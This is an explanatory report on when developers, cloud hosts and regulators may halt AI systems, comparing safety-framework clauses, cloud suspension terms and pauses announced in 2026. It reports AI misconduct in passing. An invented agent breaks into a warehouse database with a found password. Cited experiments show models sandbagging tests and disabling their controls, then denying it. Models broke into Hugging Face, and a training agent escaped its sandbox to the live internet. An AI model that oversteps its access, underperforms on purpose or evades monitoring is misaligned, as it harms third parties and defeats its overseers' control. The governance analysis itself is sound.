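# When to halt an AI system: the differing criteria of developers, cloud hosts and regulators

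## What a halting criterion is and who applies one

Halting an AI system means deliberately ending a run, suspending someone's access, withdrawing a model from use or pausing its training. The company that trained the model (the developer) and the company whose computers or platform run it (the host) can each do this, and some governments can order it. A halting criterion is the stated condition under which one of these parties will, may or must call a halt. Developers publish their criteria in safety policies, hosts put theirs in customer contracts, and legislatures write theirs into law, so several differently worded criteria can apply to the same system at once.

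In an invented case, a freight broker uses an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself and has access to tools such as email and databases. A developer supplies the model, and a host runs the agent's program on its servers. One Friday evening the broker tells the agent to find cheaper warehouse space and goes home. The agent finds a password in an old email, uses it to enter a warehouse company's database, copies the price lists of forty customers and keeps returning to copy more. By Saturday the warehouse company has complained to the developer, the host and the regulator, and each checks its own condition for acting.

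- The developer's policy: *We will withdraw a model if our safety team finds strong evidence that it could help someone cause mass casualties.*
- The host's terms: *We may suspend a customer whose software is attacking our network or our other customers.*
- The regulator's statute: *Where a model on public release has caused a death or more than $10 million in damage, the agency may order its developer to withdraw it.*

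Copying the price lists causes no deaths, the warehouse company keeps its database with a rival host, and the damage so far is perhaps $40,000. None of the three conditions is met, so the agent keeps copying until the broker returns on Monday.

### What each party can stop

When customers use a model through the developer's own interface, its weights (the numbers that make it up) never leave the developer's servers (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The developer can therefore refuse one account or cut off everyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds gentler options, such as returning to an earlier version known to be safe or restricting what agents can do. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

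The host controls the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes how a host could restrict a customer's computing power or disable a system that is out of control, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. A regulator cannot shut down a system directly, so it orders companies to do so. The customer can also turn off its own application, as the broker does on Monday.

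Each of these halts is partial, and none brings back the price lists. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, Perez (2026) observes that an agent's program and its model usually run on different firms' servers. If the host shuts down the program, the model goes on serving its other users. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.

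### The six elements of a criterion

To apply a halting criterion, someone has to settle what to measure, what threshold to use, which systems and stages are covered, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, and whether halting is then required or only permitted. The three clauses in the freight case differ on these points, and the host's clause leaves two of them open.

| Element | Developer | Host | Regulator |
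|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | What the model could help someone do | Whom the software is attacking | Harm already done |
| Threshold | Mass casualties | Any attack | One death, or $10 million |
| Systems and stages | Any of its models in use | Software on its machines | Models on public release |
| Evidence | "Strong evidence" | Not stated | The harm has happened |
| Who decides | The developer's safety team | Not stated | The agency |
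| Required or allowed | Required | Allowed | Allowed |

What a criterion measures largely determines how early it can trigger a halt. The regulator has to wait for damage, whereas a clause about conduct, such as *Halt any agent that logs in to a computer without permission*, would have covered the freight agent on Friday night. Perez finds that courts and agencies are reasonably good at stopping a technology once its harm is visible and public. They are much worse at stopping small harms before they add up, and at stopping catastrophes that unfold faster than anyone can build a legal record.

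The threshold is the level of harm, risk or capability that meets the criterion. Adding *on more than three computers in one day* to the clause about logins would give it a threshold that any engineer could check. Real commitments can lack a threshold, as Magic's promise to pause development "in the worst case" did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, scored the developer at 25 percent for that promise and recommended an explicit threshold.

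A policy that applies to "models that the public can use" leaves out models still in training or under test, a gap that is easy to overlook. The omission can be serious because, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the models that developers run internally will most often be more capable than the ones they sell, and may have fewer safeguards.

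A party that must act on *credible reason to suspect* a break-in will sometimes cut off customers over a false alarm, but if it must wait until it *has confirmed* the break-in, it will sometimes act too late. An AI system can also spoil the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, or disabled the controls on them and then denied it. These situations were staged, and nobody knows how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, a commitment such as *We will pause training if the model passes our hacking test* is a weaker safeguard than it looks if the model may fail the test on purpose.

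A criterion that includes the phrase *in the judgment of the company's head of security* specifies who decides whether it has been met. This is a natural choice because the company knows its own system best, but the company also has the most to lose from a halt. Perez uses the term "self-judging trigger" for a legal threshold that the regulated company itself decides whether it has crossed, and finds such triggers often in AI law. With an escalator, by contrast, anyone nearby may press the red stop button. That works because the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. When many businesses depend on an AI model, the hazard may be harder to see and stopping the model may not be safe.

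The last element often depends on one verb. *We must suspend the account* requires the host to act once the condition is met, while *We may suspend the account* lets the host agree that the condition holds and do nothing. Perez offers some evidence that this happens. In 972 of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. These figures are rough, because two language models did most of the sorting, unused stops are hard to distinguish from missing ones in borderline cases, and a database of things that went wrong will contain few stops that quietly worked. Still, available stops went unused in about a third of the cases where nobody stopped the system, which is a lot, and clearer permission to halt would probably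 not have changed all of them.

The list omits the technical means of halting a system because they are not part of a criterion. A host can write a good clause on halting a model even if it has no way to switch that model off.

### Halting criteria and reporting criteria

A reporting criterion is the stated condition under which a party must tell an authority about an incident, whether or not anyone halts the system. It has the same six elements as a halting criterion, so the two are easy to confuse, especially in statutes. In the freight case, a law requiring the developer to report the break-in within a day would have produced a report by Saturday night but left the agent running. California and New York both require developers to report certain grave incidents, but Perez notes that neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

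Reporting and halting also call for different thresholds. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports exist to produce information, so it makes little sense to require a company to know how dangerous an event was before it has to report it. A short report takes little effort, but a halt takes a service away from people who may be relying on it, which can justify requiring more harm or better evidence before a halt than before a report.

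The same separation applies to hosts. Heim and colleagues treat cutting off a customer and informing a government as different functions, and think that in many cases a host should not share its records with the authorities unless existing law entitles them to those records. A host could therefore properly suspend an agent without reporting it.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast. An instruction to drive reasonably is a standard because the driver has to judge what is reasonable for the road and weather, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, defines the difference by this timing and treats complexity as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or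 complex.

Kaplow's central point is that rules typically cost more to create, since somebody has to work out the right answer before the situation arises, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who assesses them later. Either one is written once but applied repeatedly, so which is cheaper depends on how often it is used. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard and saves *A* on each use, it is cheaper overall after *W*/*A* uses. For example, if the extra drafting costs $1 million and each use saves $10,000 of staff time, the rule breaks even at the hundredth use. A large host that deals with misbehaving agents every day would get there within months. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its best model may face the question once a year or less, so on cost alone it would do better with a standard.

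Applying a halting standard also takes time as well as money. While the host's lawyers discuss whether the freight agent is behaving *unsafely*, it is still copying files. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can work out how it applies with little effort or expense than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. Under such a standard, an engineer on duty on a Saturday night has to decide whether to cut off a paying customer before knowing what the standard requires.

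Rules can halt harmless agents and miss harmful ones. For example, a rule to halt any agent that contacts a computer outside its approved list would stop an agent that looked up a weather forecast on an unlisted computer, but miss one that emptied a bank account through an approved computer.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the distinction to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They treat it as a spectrum and advise regulators to start mostly with broad principles (close to what Kaplow calls standards), monitor compliance closely, and become more specific over time. They recommend this because the risks are changing and poorly understood, developers are best placed to work out safety practices, and detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their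 assumptions are wrong. Their advice concerns safety requirements in general, such as testing and security, where a regulator can spend months reviewing a company's work. It applies less well to a halt that someone must decide on within hours.

A government may also halt a system without publishing a criterion of either kind. An export-control letter that Rozenshtein calls "standardless" led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

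### Ambiguity and mismatch

A set of halting criteria can fail because informed people can read one of them in more than one way (ambiguity), or because the criteria are each clear but differ from one another (mismatch).

The host's clause in the freight case is ambiguous. Even if the warehouse company had been one of the host's customers, the staff would have had to decide whether logging in with a genuine password and copying files is *attacking*. One engineer might say that any unauthorized entry is an attack, and another that an attack has to damage or disrupt something. The developer's and regulator's clauses are clear on these facts. One is about mass casualties and the other about deaths and financial losses, so neither covers a stolen price list. Wording each clause more clearly, without changing what it is meant to cover, would not close that gap.

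Both rules and standards can be ambiguous, though standards are more prone to it. A rule that counts *injuries* is ambiguous until someone decides whether psychological harm is one. A standard can be clear in a particular case, since there is little doubt that an agent shutting down a hospital's computers is *behaving unsafely*. Shared wording can be ambiguous too. California, New York and Illinois use identical words to define the incidents that developers must report, so there is no mismatch among them on that point. But Arnold and Llerena find that one phrase in the definition, about a model's use of "deceptive techniques", supports two readings of the same real incident.

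A party can fix ambiguity alone, by redrafting its criterion or publishing worked examples, but fixing a mismatch takes agreement between parties. Some mismatch is better left in place. Heim and colleagues think that a host could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and measure how much computing power the customer uses. That information doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so a host that adopted a developer's criterion based on that risk would have no means of applying it.

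## Developers' criteria for pausing or withdrawing a model

Developers can test a model's capabilities before any customer uses it, so most of their halting criteria concern capability. Many of these criteria go back to May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, including the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

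The governments at the summit left the companies to decide what was intolerable. Signatories were supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. The Seoul text settled two of the six elements of a halting criterion, by covering development as well as release and by making halting compulsory. Each of the sixteen companies decided the other four for itself, so they could all keep their commitments and still halt at different points.

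### The halting clauses of five developers

Developers revise their frameworks often, so the date of a clause matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

OpenAI has the firmest clause of the five. Its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) that are good enough for that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new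 kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group. The clause makes the halt mandatory, but it is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a company can specify a safeguard well before building it.

Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Under the first version of its policy, from 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the replacement, it will delay development if its leaders both think the risk of catastrophe is significant and believe that Anthropic has a "significant lead" over its rivals. The rest of the policy relies more on published risk reports and outside reviews of them.

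Google DeepMind's firmest commitment in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework is to withhold any model that reaches one of its listed "critical capability levels" until an internal governance body has accepted the argument that the model is safe. This has an advantage over a promise to pause training, because the model stays unreleased if the governance body is slow or can't agree, whereas a training run continues until someone stops it.

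Meta's February 2025 framework calls for the company to "stop development" only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has listed and Meta has found no way to mitigate the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework includes a temporary full shutdown among the steps the company might take if leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase" the likelihood of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" implies that some increases are justified, and xAI is the one that decides which increases qualify.

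xAI also set numerical thresholds for release, which is rare. One of them was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Any engineer could check that threshold, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

| Developer | What it measures | Threshold | What it halts | Who decides | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Risk of catastrophe, and its own lead over rivals | A significant risk and a "significant lead" | Development and release | Its leaders | Will delay |
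| OpenAI (2025) | What the model can do | The Critical level | Further development | Its leaders, on internal advice | Will halt |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | What the model can do | A critical capability level without an accepted safety argument | Release | An internal governance body | Will not release |
| Meta (2025) | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It would, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Development | Its senior leaders | Will stop |
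| xAI (2025) | How far a running system raises the likelihood of a catastrophe | "Materially and unjustifiably" | The running system | xAI | Might shut down |

Each of the five companies judges for itself whether its own condition has been met, so these are self-judging triggers in Perez's sense. The table has no column for the strength of evidence because the clauses mostly leave open how strong it must be. This matters because tests of a new model rarely give a clear answer, and OpenAI had to decide for itself in August 2026 how much evidence was enough.

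### Marginal risk and total risk

Because Meta's criterion includes the word "uniquely", it concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other available models and tools already allow. The alternative is to measure the model's total risk regardless of what else is available, and the same model can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose 1,000 people try to make a dangerous pathogen in one year. Ten would succeed with a rival's model that is already on sale, and 11 would succeed with a new model. The new model's developer has promised not to release anything that leads to more than 2 successes. The developer must hold the model back if the promise covers total risk, which is 11 successes, but can release it if the promise covers marginal risk, which is 11 − 10 = 1.

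There is a decent argument for the marginal test. Holding back the new model deprives every legitimate user of the better product but prevents only one success, because the other ten people can use the rival's model. A developer that halts a model based on its total risk may therefore give up a lot for very little safety.

This test weakens over time because each release can raise the baseline. Once the new model is on sale, the next developer starts from 11 successes. If the baseline is *b* successes and each of *n* developers in turn adds the permitted *m*, the total rises to *b* + *nm*. Five releases that each add 2 would raise a baseline of 10 to 20, even though each model passes its developer's test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, found that several developers measure risk relative to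 competitors and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time.

A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. OpenAI uses something close to one when it chooses which kinds of harm to track. It asks whether people could already cause the harm without frontier AI, using the tools available in about 2021. Later model releases don't change that baseline.

### Clauses about competitors

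OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it confirms the facts, announces the change publicly, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the other developer.

These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's filters would cut the 11 successes with its model to 1, and the rival's model, with which 10 people succeed, has no filters. OpenAI could loosen its filters until 9 people succeeded and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had hardly changed, since anyone its filters stopped could already have switched to the rival's model. In effect, the least careful developer sets the minimum standard for every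 developer with such a clause. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

Anthropic's clause differs in that the halt itself depends on the competition. A dangerous model could meet the criterion in March, when Anthropic is well ahead, but not in April, after a rival has caught up, even though the model hasn't changed. Google DeepMind has made a related point, that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

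It is more honest for a developer to include a competitor clause than to make an unconditional promise it expects to break under competitive pressure. But the clause requires the developer to judge how far ahead or how careful its rivals are, usually without access to their internal work.

### The assessment of twelve frameworks

SaferAI's December 2025 assessment is the most detailed check of what the frameworks commit companies to. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of framework and criterion, they gave a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

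The scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company had already written down each commitment needed to reach that score, which is evidence against the excuse that better commitments are impractical.

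By the same calculation, copying would help least with risk analysis, which covers setting thresholds. The best practices there add up to only 39 percent, compared with 75 percent for governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits the decision. A company could therefore improve its decision-making by borrowing from its peers, but it would have to do much of the work of setting a good threshold itself.

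The study's main criticism of the companies' criteria for halting was that they were vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

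These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with cautious staff but a poor document would score badly. They reflect whether a commitment is present more than its quality, and the researchers accept that the scoring is partly subjective. The scoring criteria also come from earlier work by one of the researchers, and a company might reasonably doubt that a framework for AI should look like one for a nuclear plant. But the finding on vagueness doesn't depend much on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a clause contains "may consider".

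A company's lawyers may also prefer vague wording such as "may consider pausing", which largely avoids the legal risk of a firm promise to pause. The researchers note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

### Weaker promises and the companies' reasons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, accuses developers of weakening their promises to pause. SaferAI similarly found in 2025 that some commitments had become less specific or weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy two months later is the clearest example. According to Semafor, the old policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, while the new one allows more flexible responses.

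Explaining the change, an Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

OpenAI met similar criticism over its April 2025 revision. One critic quoted in Fortune (2025) accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but welcomed the update overall. Others objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers. As a result, a model extremely good at manipulating voters would no longer reach any level at which OpenAI had promised to stop. A policy researcher at RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for its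 usage rules or for wider regulation.

A serious argument against unilateral commitments is that if the most careful developer stops for a year and the others continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. The argument is much weaker against short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026 without any agreement that the other would do the same, so a developer can evidently stop alone for a few weeks without falling far behind, though none has tried it for a year.

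A company's firm public promise not to train past a certain level without safeguards gives its staff a deadline for getting those safeguards ready, so the promise can do good even if the company never has to pause. If the company replaces it with a promise that depends on its lead over rivals, staff lose that deadline, because nobody knows when the new promise will apply.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

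On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet a new set of security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical.

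Of the halts that developers announced that summer and autumn, OpenAI's slowdown of the Astra release seems most likely to have followed from a written threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI also chose a cautious standard of evidence, acting when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level rather than waiting for confirmation.

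But OpenAI's actions differed from what the clause describes, which is a halt to "further development". On 18 August, some Astra training and testing was still going on because it met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had by then specified adequate safeguards, so the clause no longer applied. A critic could argue that a halt to development means all of it. Although the clause looks firm, its wording supports either reading.

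The framework also doesn't explain everything that OpenAI stopped. The two-week pause covered its latest models intended for deployment, not Astra alone. OpenAI also cited a July incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for slowing down, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In remarks that Axios quoted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it had always told people it would act "if we felt" a certain way about a model's capabilities. The written threshold gave OpenAI a reason to pause, and its leaders then decided how much to stop and for how long.

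The 18 August post also contains a halting criterion that is better written than the framework's. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

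This criterion concerns conduct, so it can apply before any damage occurs and without a judgment of how capable the model is. It specifies who decides and how long they have. Most importantly, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. One drawback is the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of that used by the work being monitored. The criterion also covers only OpenAI's own research, so it would not apply to a customer's agent such as the freight broker's.

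### The incident of 20 September and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for further gaps. Kahn (2026) observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

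The pause was public by 26 September. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI explained this halt by pointing to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It did not mention a capability threshold. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once an assumption in the safety case proved false, OpenAI no longer had a good argument for continuing, even though the agent had done nothing worse than talk to a chatbot.

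A sensible written criterion would be to halt a system if an assumption in its safety case proves false. The criterion would be specific to each system, because each safety case lists its own assumptions, and nobody would have to wait for harm before halting. In September, though, OpenAI said it had "subsequently decided" on the wider pause, which suggests that its leaders made the choice at the time.

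On 28 September, a week after the incident, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). That phrase doesn't identify the bar. It can't simply have been the Critical level in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at that level less than four weeks earlier. The decision looks like a cautious judgment, but an outsider couldn't use it to predict what will happen to the next model.

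### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training environments after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs its models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". Anthropic therefore had written conditions for ending this effort, but it seems to have begun the effort in response to events.

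On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the larger pause, a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. The delay moves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Smaller research projects continue. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

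Of the pauses, this one most clearly depends on judgment. A higher standard of safety is a reason rather than a threshold, and the condition for restarting is that Anthropic be satisfied. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also contains a halting criterion for the whole company. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The wording is firm, but the criterion depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside the company can check.

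Critics of vague frameworks worried that discretion would let companies avoid halting, but in these months both companies used it to halt when no clause clearly required them to. A strict reading of their frameworks would have led to fewer halts. This is weaker evidence for relying on discretion than it seems, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose that they considered one and decided against it. Anthropic's summer pauses became public only afterwards.

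In November, Anthropic adopted a fixed waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous the model is, but someone must still judge whether it advances the frontier. Amodei wants legislation to go further, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models that are significantly more capable. He also wants the law to stop developers from training or releasing a model above a given level of ability unless their safeguards have improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is close to the promise Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

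## Cloud hosts' grounds for suspending a customer

Cloud hosts' criteria mostly concern the customer's conduct, unlike developers' criteria, which mostly concern a model's capabilities. Hosts set them out in the standard contract that a customer accepts when opening an account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, three of the largest hosts, rent out computers and also sell access to models that other companies developed. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so the published terms are only a guide to what a host could do to a major AI developer.

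### What permits a suspension

AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June (AWS, 2026), allows AWS to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use of the service might pose a security risk to AWS or any third party, threaten AWS's systems or other customers, expose someone to legal liability, or be fraudulent. AWS may do the same if it determines that the customer has materially breached the contract, failed to pay or become insolvent.

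This is much broader than the invented host's clause in the freight case, which covered only attacks on the host's own network and customers. The freight agent's visits to the warehouse database are a security risk to a third party, so AWS could cut off the broker on Saturday even though a rival hosts the database. AWS wouldn't need to show that anyone had lost money, because the liability ground requires only that the customer's use "could" lead to liability.

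Under its October 2025 terms, Google may suspend the service if a customer breaks the acceptable use policy and doesn't correct the violation within 24 hours of being asked (Google, 2025). It may suspend immediately if it reasonably believes this is needed to protect its services, its infrastructure or its other customers. It may also suspend immediately if it suspects that an outsider has broken in, if the law requires it, or if the customer has breached a separate list of restrictions.

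That list includes a ban on using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, the immediate route therefore covers every breach that the slower route gives a customer 24 hours to fix. A customer could argue that this makes the 24 hours pointless, and a court might agree. Until the question is settled, a customer that breaks the policy can't be sure of getting that time.

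Google lists no change to its suspension section between October 2025 and June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that a September update mainly expanded Google's powers over billing, including by letting it suspend some customers who seem unlikely to pay.

Microsoft's standard terms also ban attempts to get into other people's networks and accounts. Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

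| Ground | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the host or its other customers | Immediately, on notice | Immediately |
| Risk to outsiders | Immediately, on notice | After 24 hours, if the conduct breaks the use policy |
| Breach of use rules | Immediately, if the breach is material | After 24 hours, or immediately on a literal reading |
| Legal exposure | If anyone could become liable | If the law requires immediate suspension |
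| Non-payment | Immediately, on notice | Once a payment is late |
| Required or allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Notice periods over a weekend

These periods would affect how long the freight agent kept copying. If the warehouse company complained at noon on Saturday, AWS could use its general power to suspend the broker that afternoon. Google, on its slower route, would email the broker and wait until Sunday afternoon.

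AWS also has a slower procedure for material that breaks the law or its rules. Its service terms give the customer two business days to remove the material before AWS steps in (AWS, 2026). Counted from Saturday, that period ends on Tuesday, after the broker has returned to work on Monday. AWS can skip the wait if the material is illegal or threatens its services. How quickly AWS halts a system may therefore depend on whether its staff treat the complaint as being about a customer's conduct or about a file.

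When Google suspends a project, the project's workloads shut down, users lose access and the owner gets an email, according to Google's *Project suspension guidelines*. A suspension would stop the freight agent's program and anything else the broker ran in the same project, such as its booking system.

### A right for the host and a duty for the customer

AWS and Google both write that they "may" suspend a customer. Google promises to notify a customer when it becomes aware of a breach of the use policy, but it can then leave the service running indefinitely.

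The AWS agreement permits AWS to suspend access but requires only the customer to do so. A customer that learns that one of its users has broken the rules must "immediately suspend" that user's access. This duty does little about an agent that misbehaves while unsupervised, because it begins only when the customer learns of the violation.

A mistaken suspension would hurt AWS more through lost business and reputation than through a lawsuit by the customer, so fear of being sued is probably not the main reason a host would hesitate. AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and it caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. The warehouse company has no contract with the broker's host, so it can complain but can't use the suspension clause to demand a halt.

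AWS may terminate an account immediately to comply with the "requests of governmental entities", which need not be binding orders. But it promises not to hand over a customer's content unless the law or a binding order requires it. On paper, an official could persuade AWS to close an account more easily than to disclose its contents.

### Dangerous capability and loss of control

Neither company's suspension clause mentions a model's dangerous capability or a loss of human control. The AWS acceptable use policy (2021), which predates ChatGPT, lists six bans, none of which mentions AI. They cover such things as fraud, spam and violating the security of any computer or network.

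A separate AWS (2025) policy on responsible AI, updated in January of that year, comes closer. Customers may not use AWS's AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control", or deliberately bypass a model's safety filters. They must also arrange suitable human oversight when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or medical diagnosis. These rules cover how a customer uses a model, so if a model resisted being shut down while doing permitted office work, the customer wouldn't have broken any of the listed bans.

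A dangerous capability could still be grounds for suspension under the vaguer wording of the customer agreement. If a developer used AWS to train a model that could help someone make a pathogen, AWS could argue that this use "poses a security risk" to third parties. The phrase doesn't require an attack. But it doesn't specify how dangerous the model would have to be, so the developer couldn't know in advance when AWS might act, and AWS's own staff would have little guidance.

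When an AI agent has already done something harmful, such as a break-in, a cloud host doesn't have to work out whether the customer told the agent to do it or the agent acted by itself, because the contract treats both as the customer's conduct. Google applies its acceptable use policy to customers' use of AI agents, and AWS holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it.

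Google also applies extra terms to certain models. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* of May 2026 requires anyone who wants to use a model designated "Advanced AI" to agree to let Google store and review prompts and outputs. By November, the list covered every version of Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and four OpenAI model families, including GPT Astra. The addendum doesn't state how capable a model must be to qualify, and the designation leads only to closer monitoring. Google's grounds for cutting off a customer are still failure to deal with abuse, or abuse that is recurring or severe.

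Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, applies its content rules to the models themselves. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face objected to the model's output, so it didn't have to wait for a customer to misuse the model. Disabling downloads didn't affect copies that people already had.

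### Withdrawing a model from every customer

A host that sells access to a model can also withdraw it from all customers. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, with exceptions for an emergency, a risk of harm to AWS or its services, and legal compliance. Google makes a similar promise, with an exception for "a material security risk".

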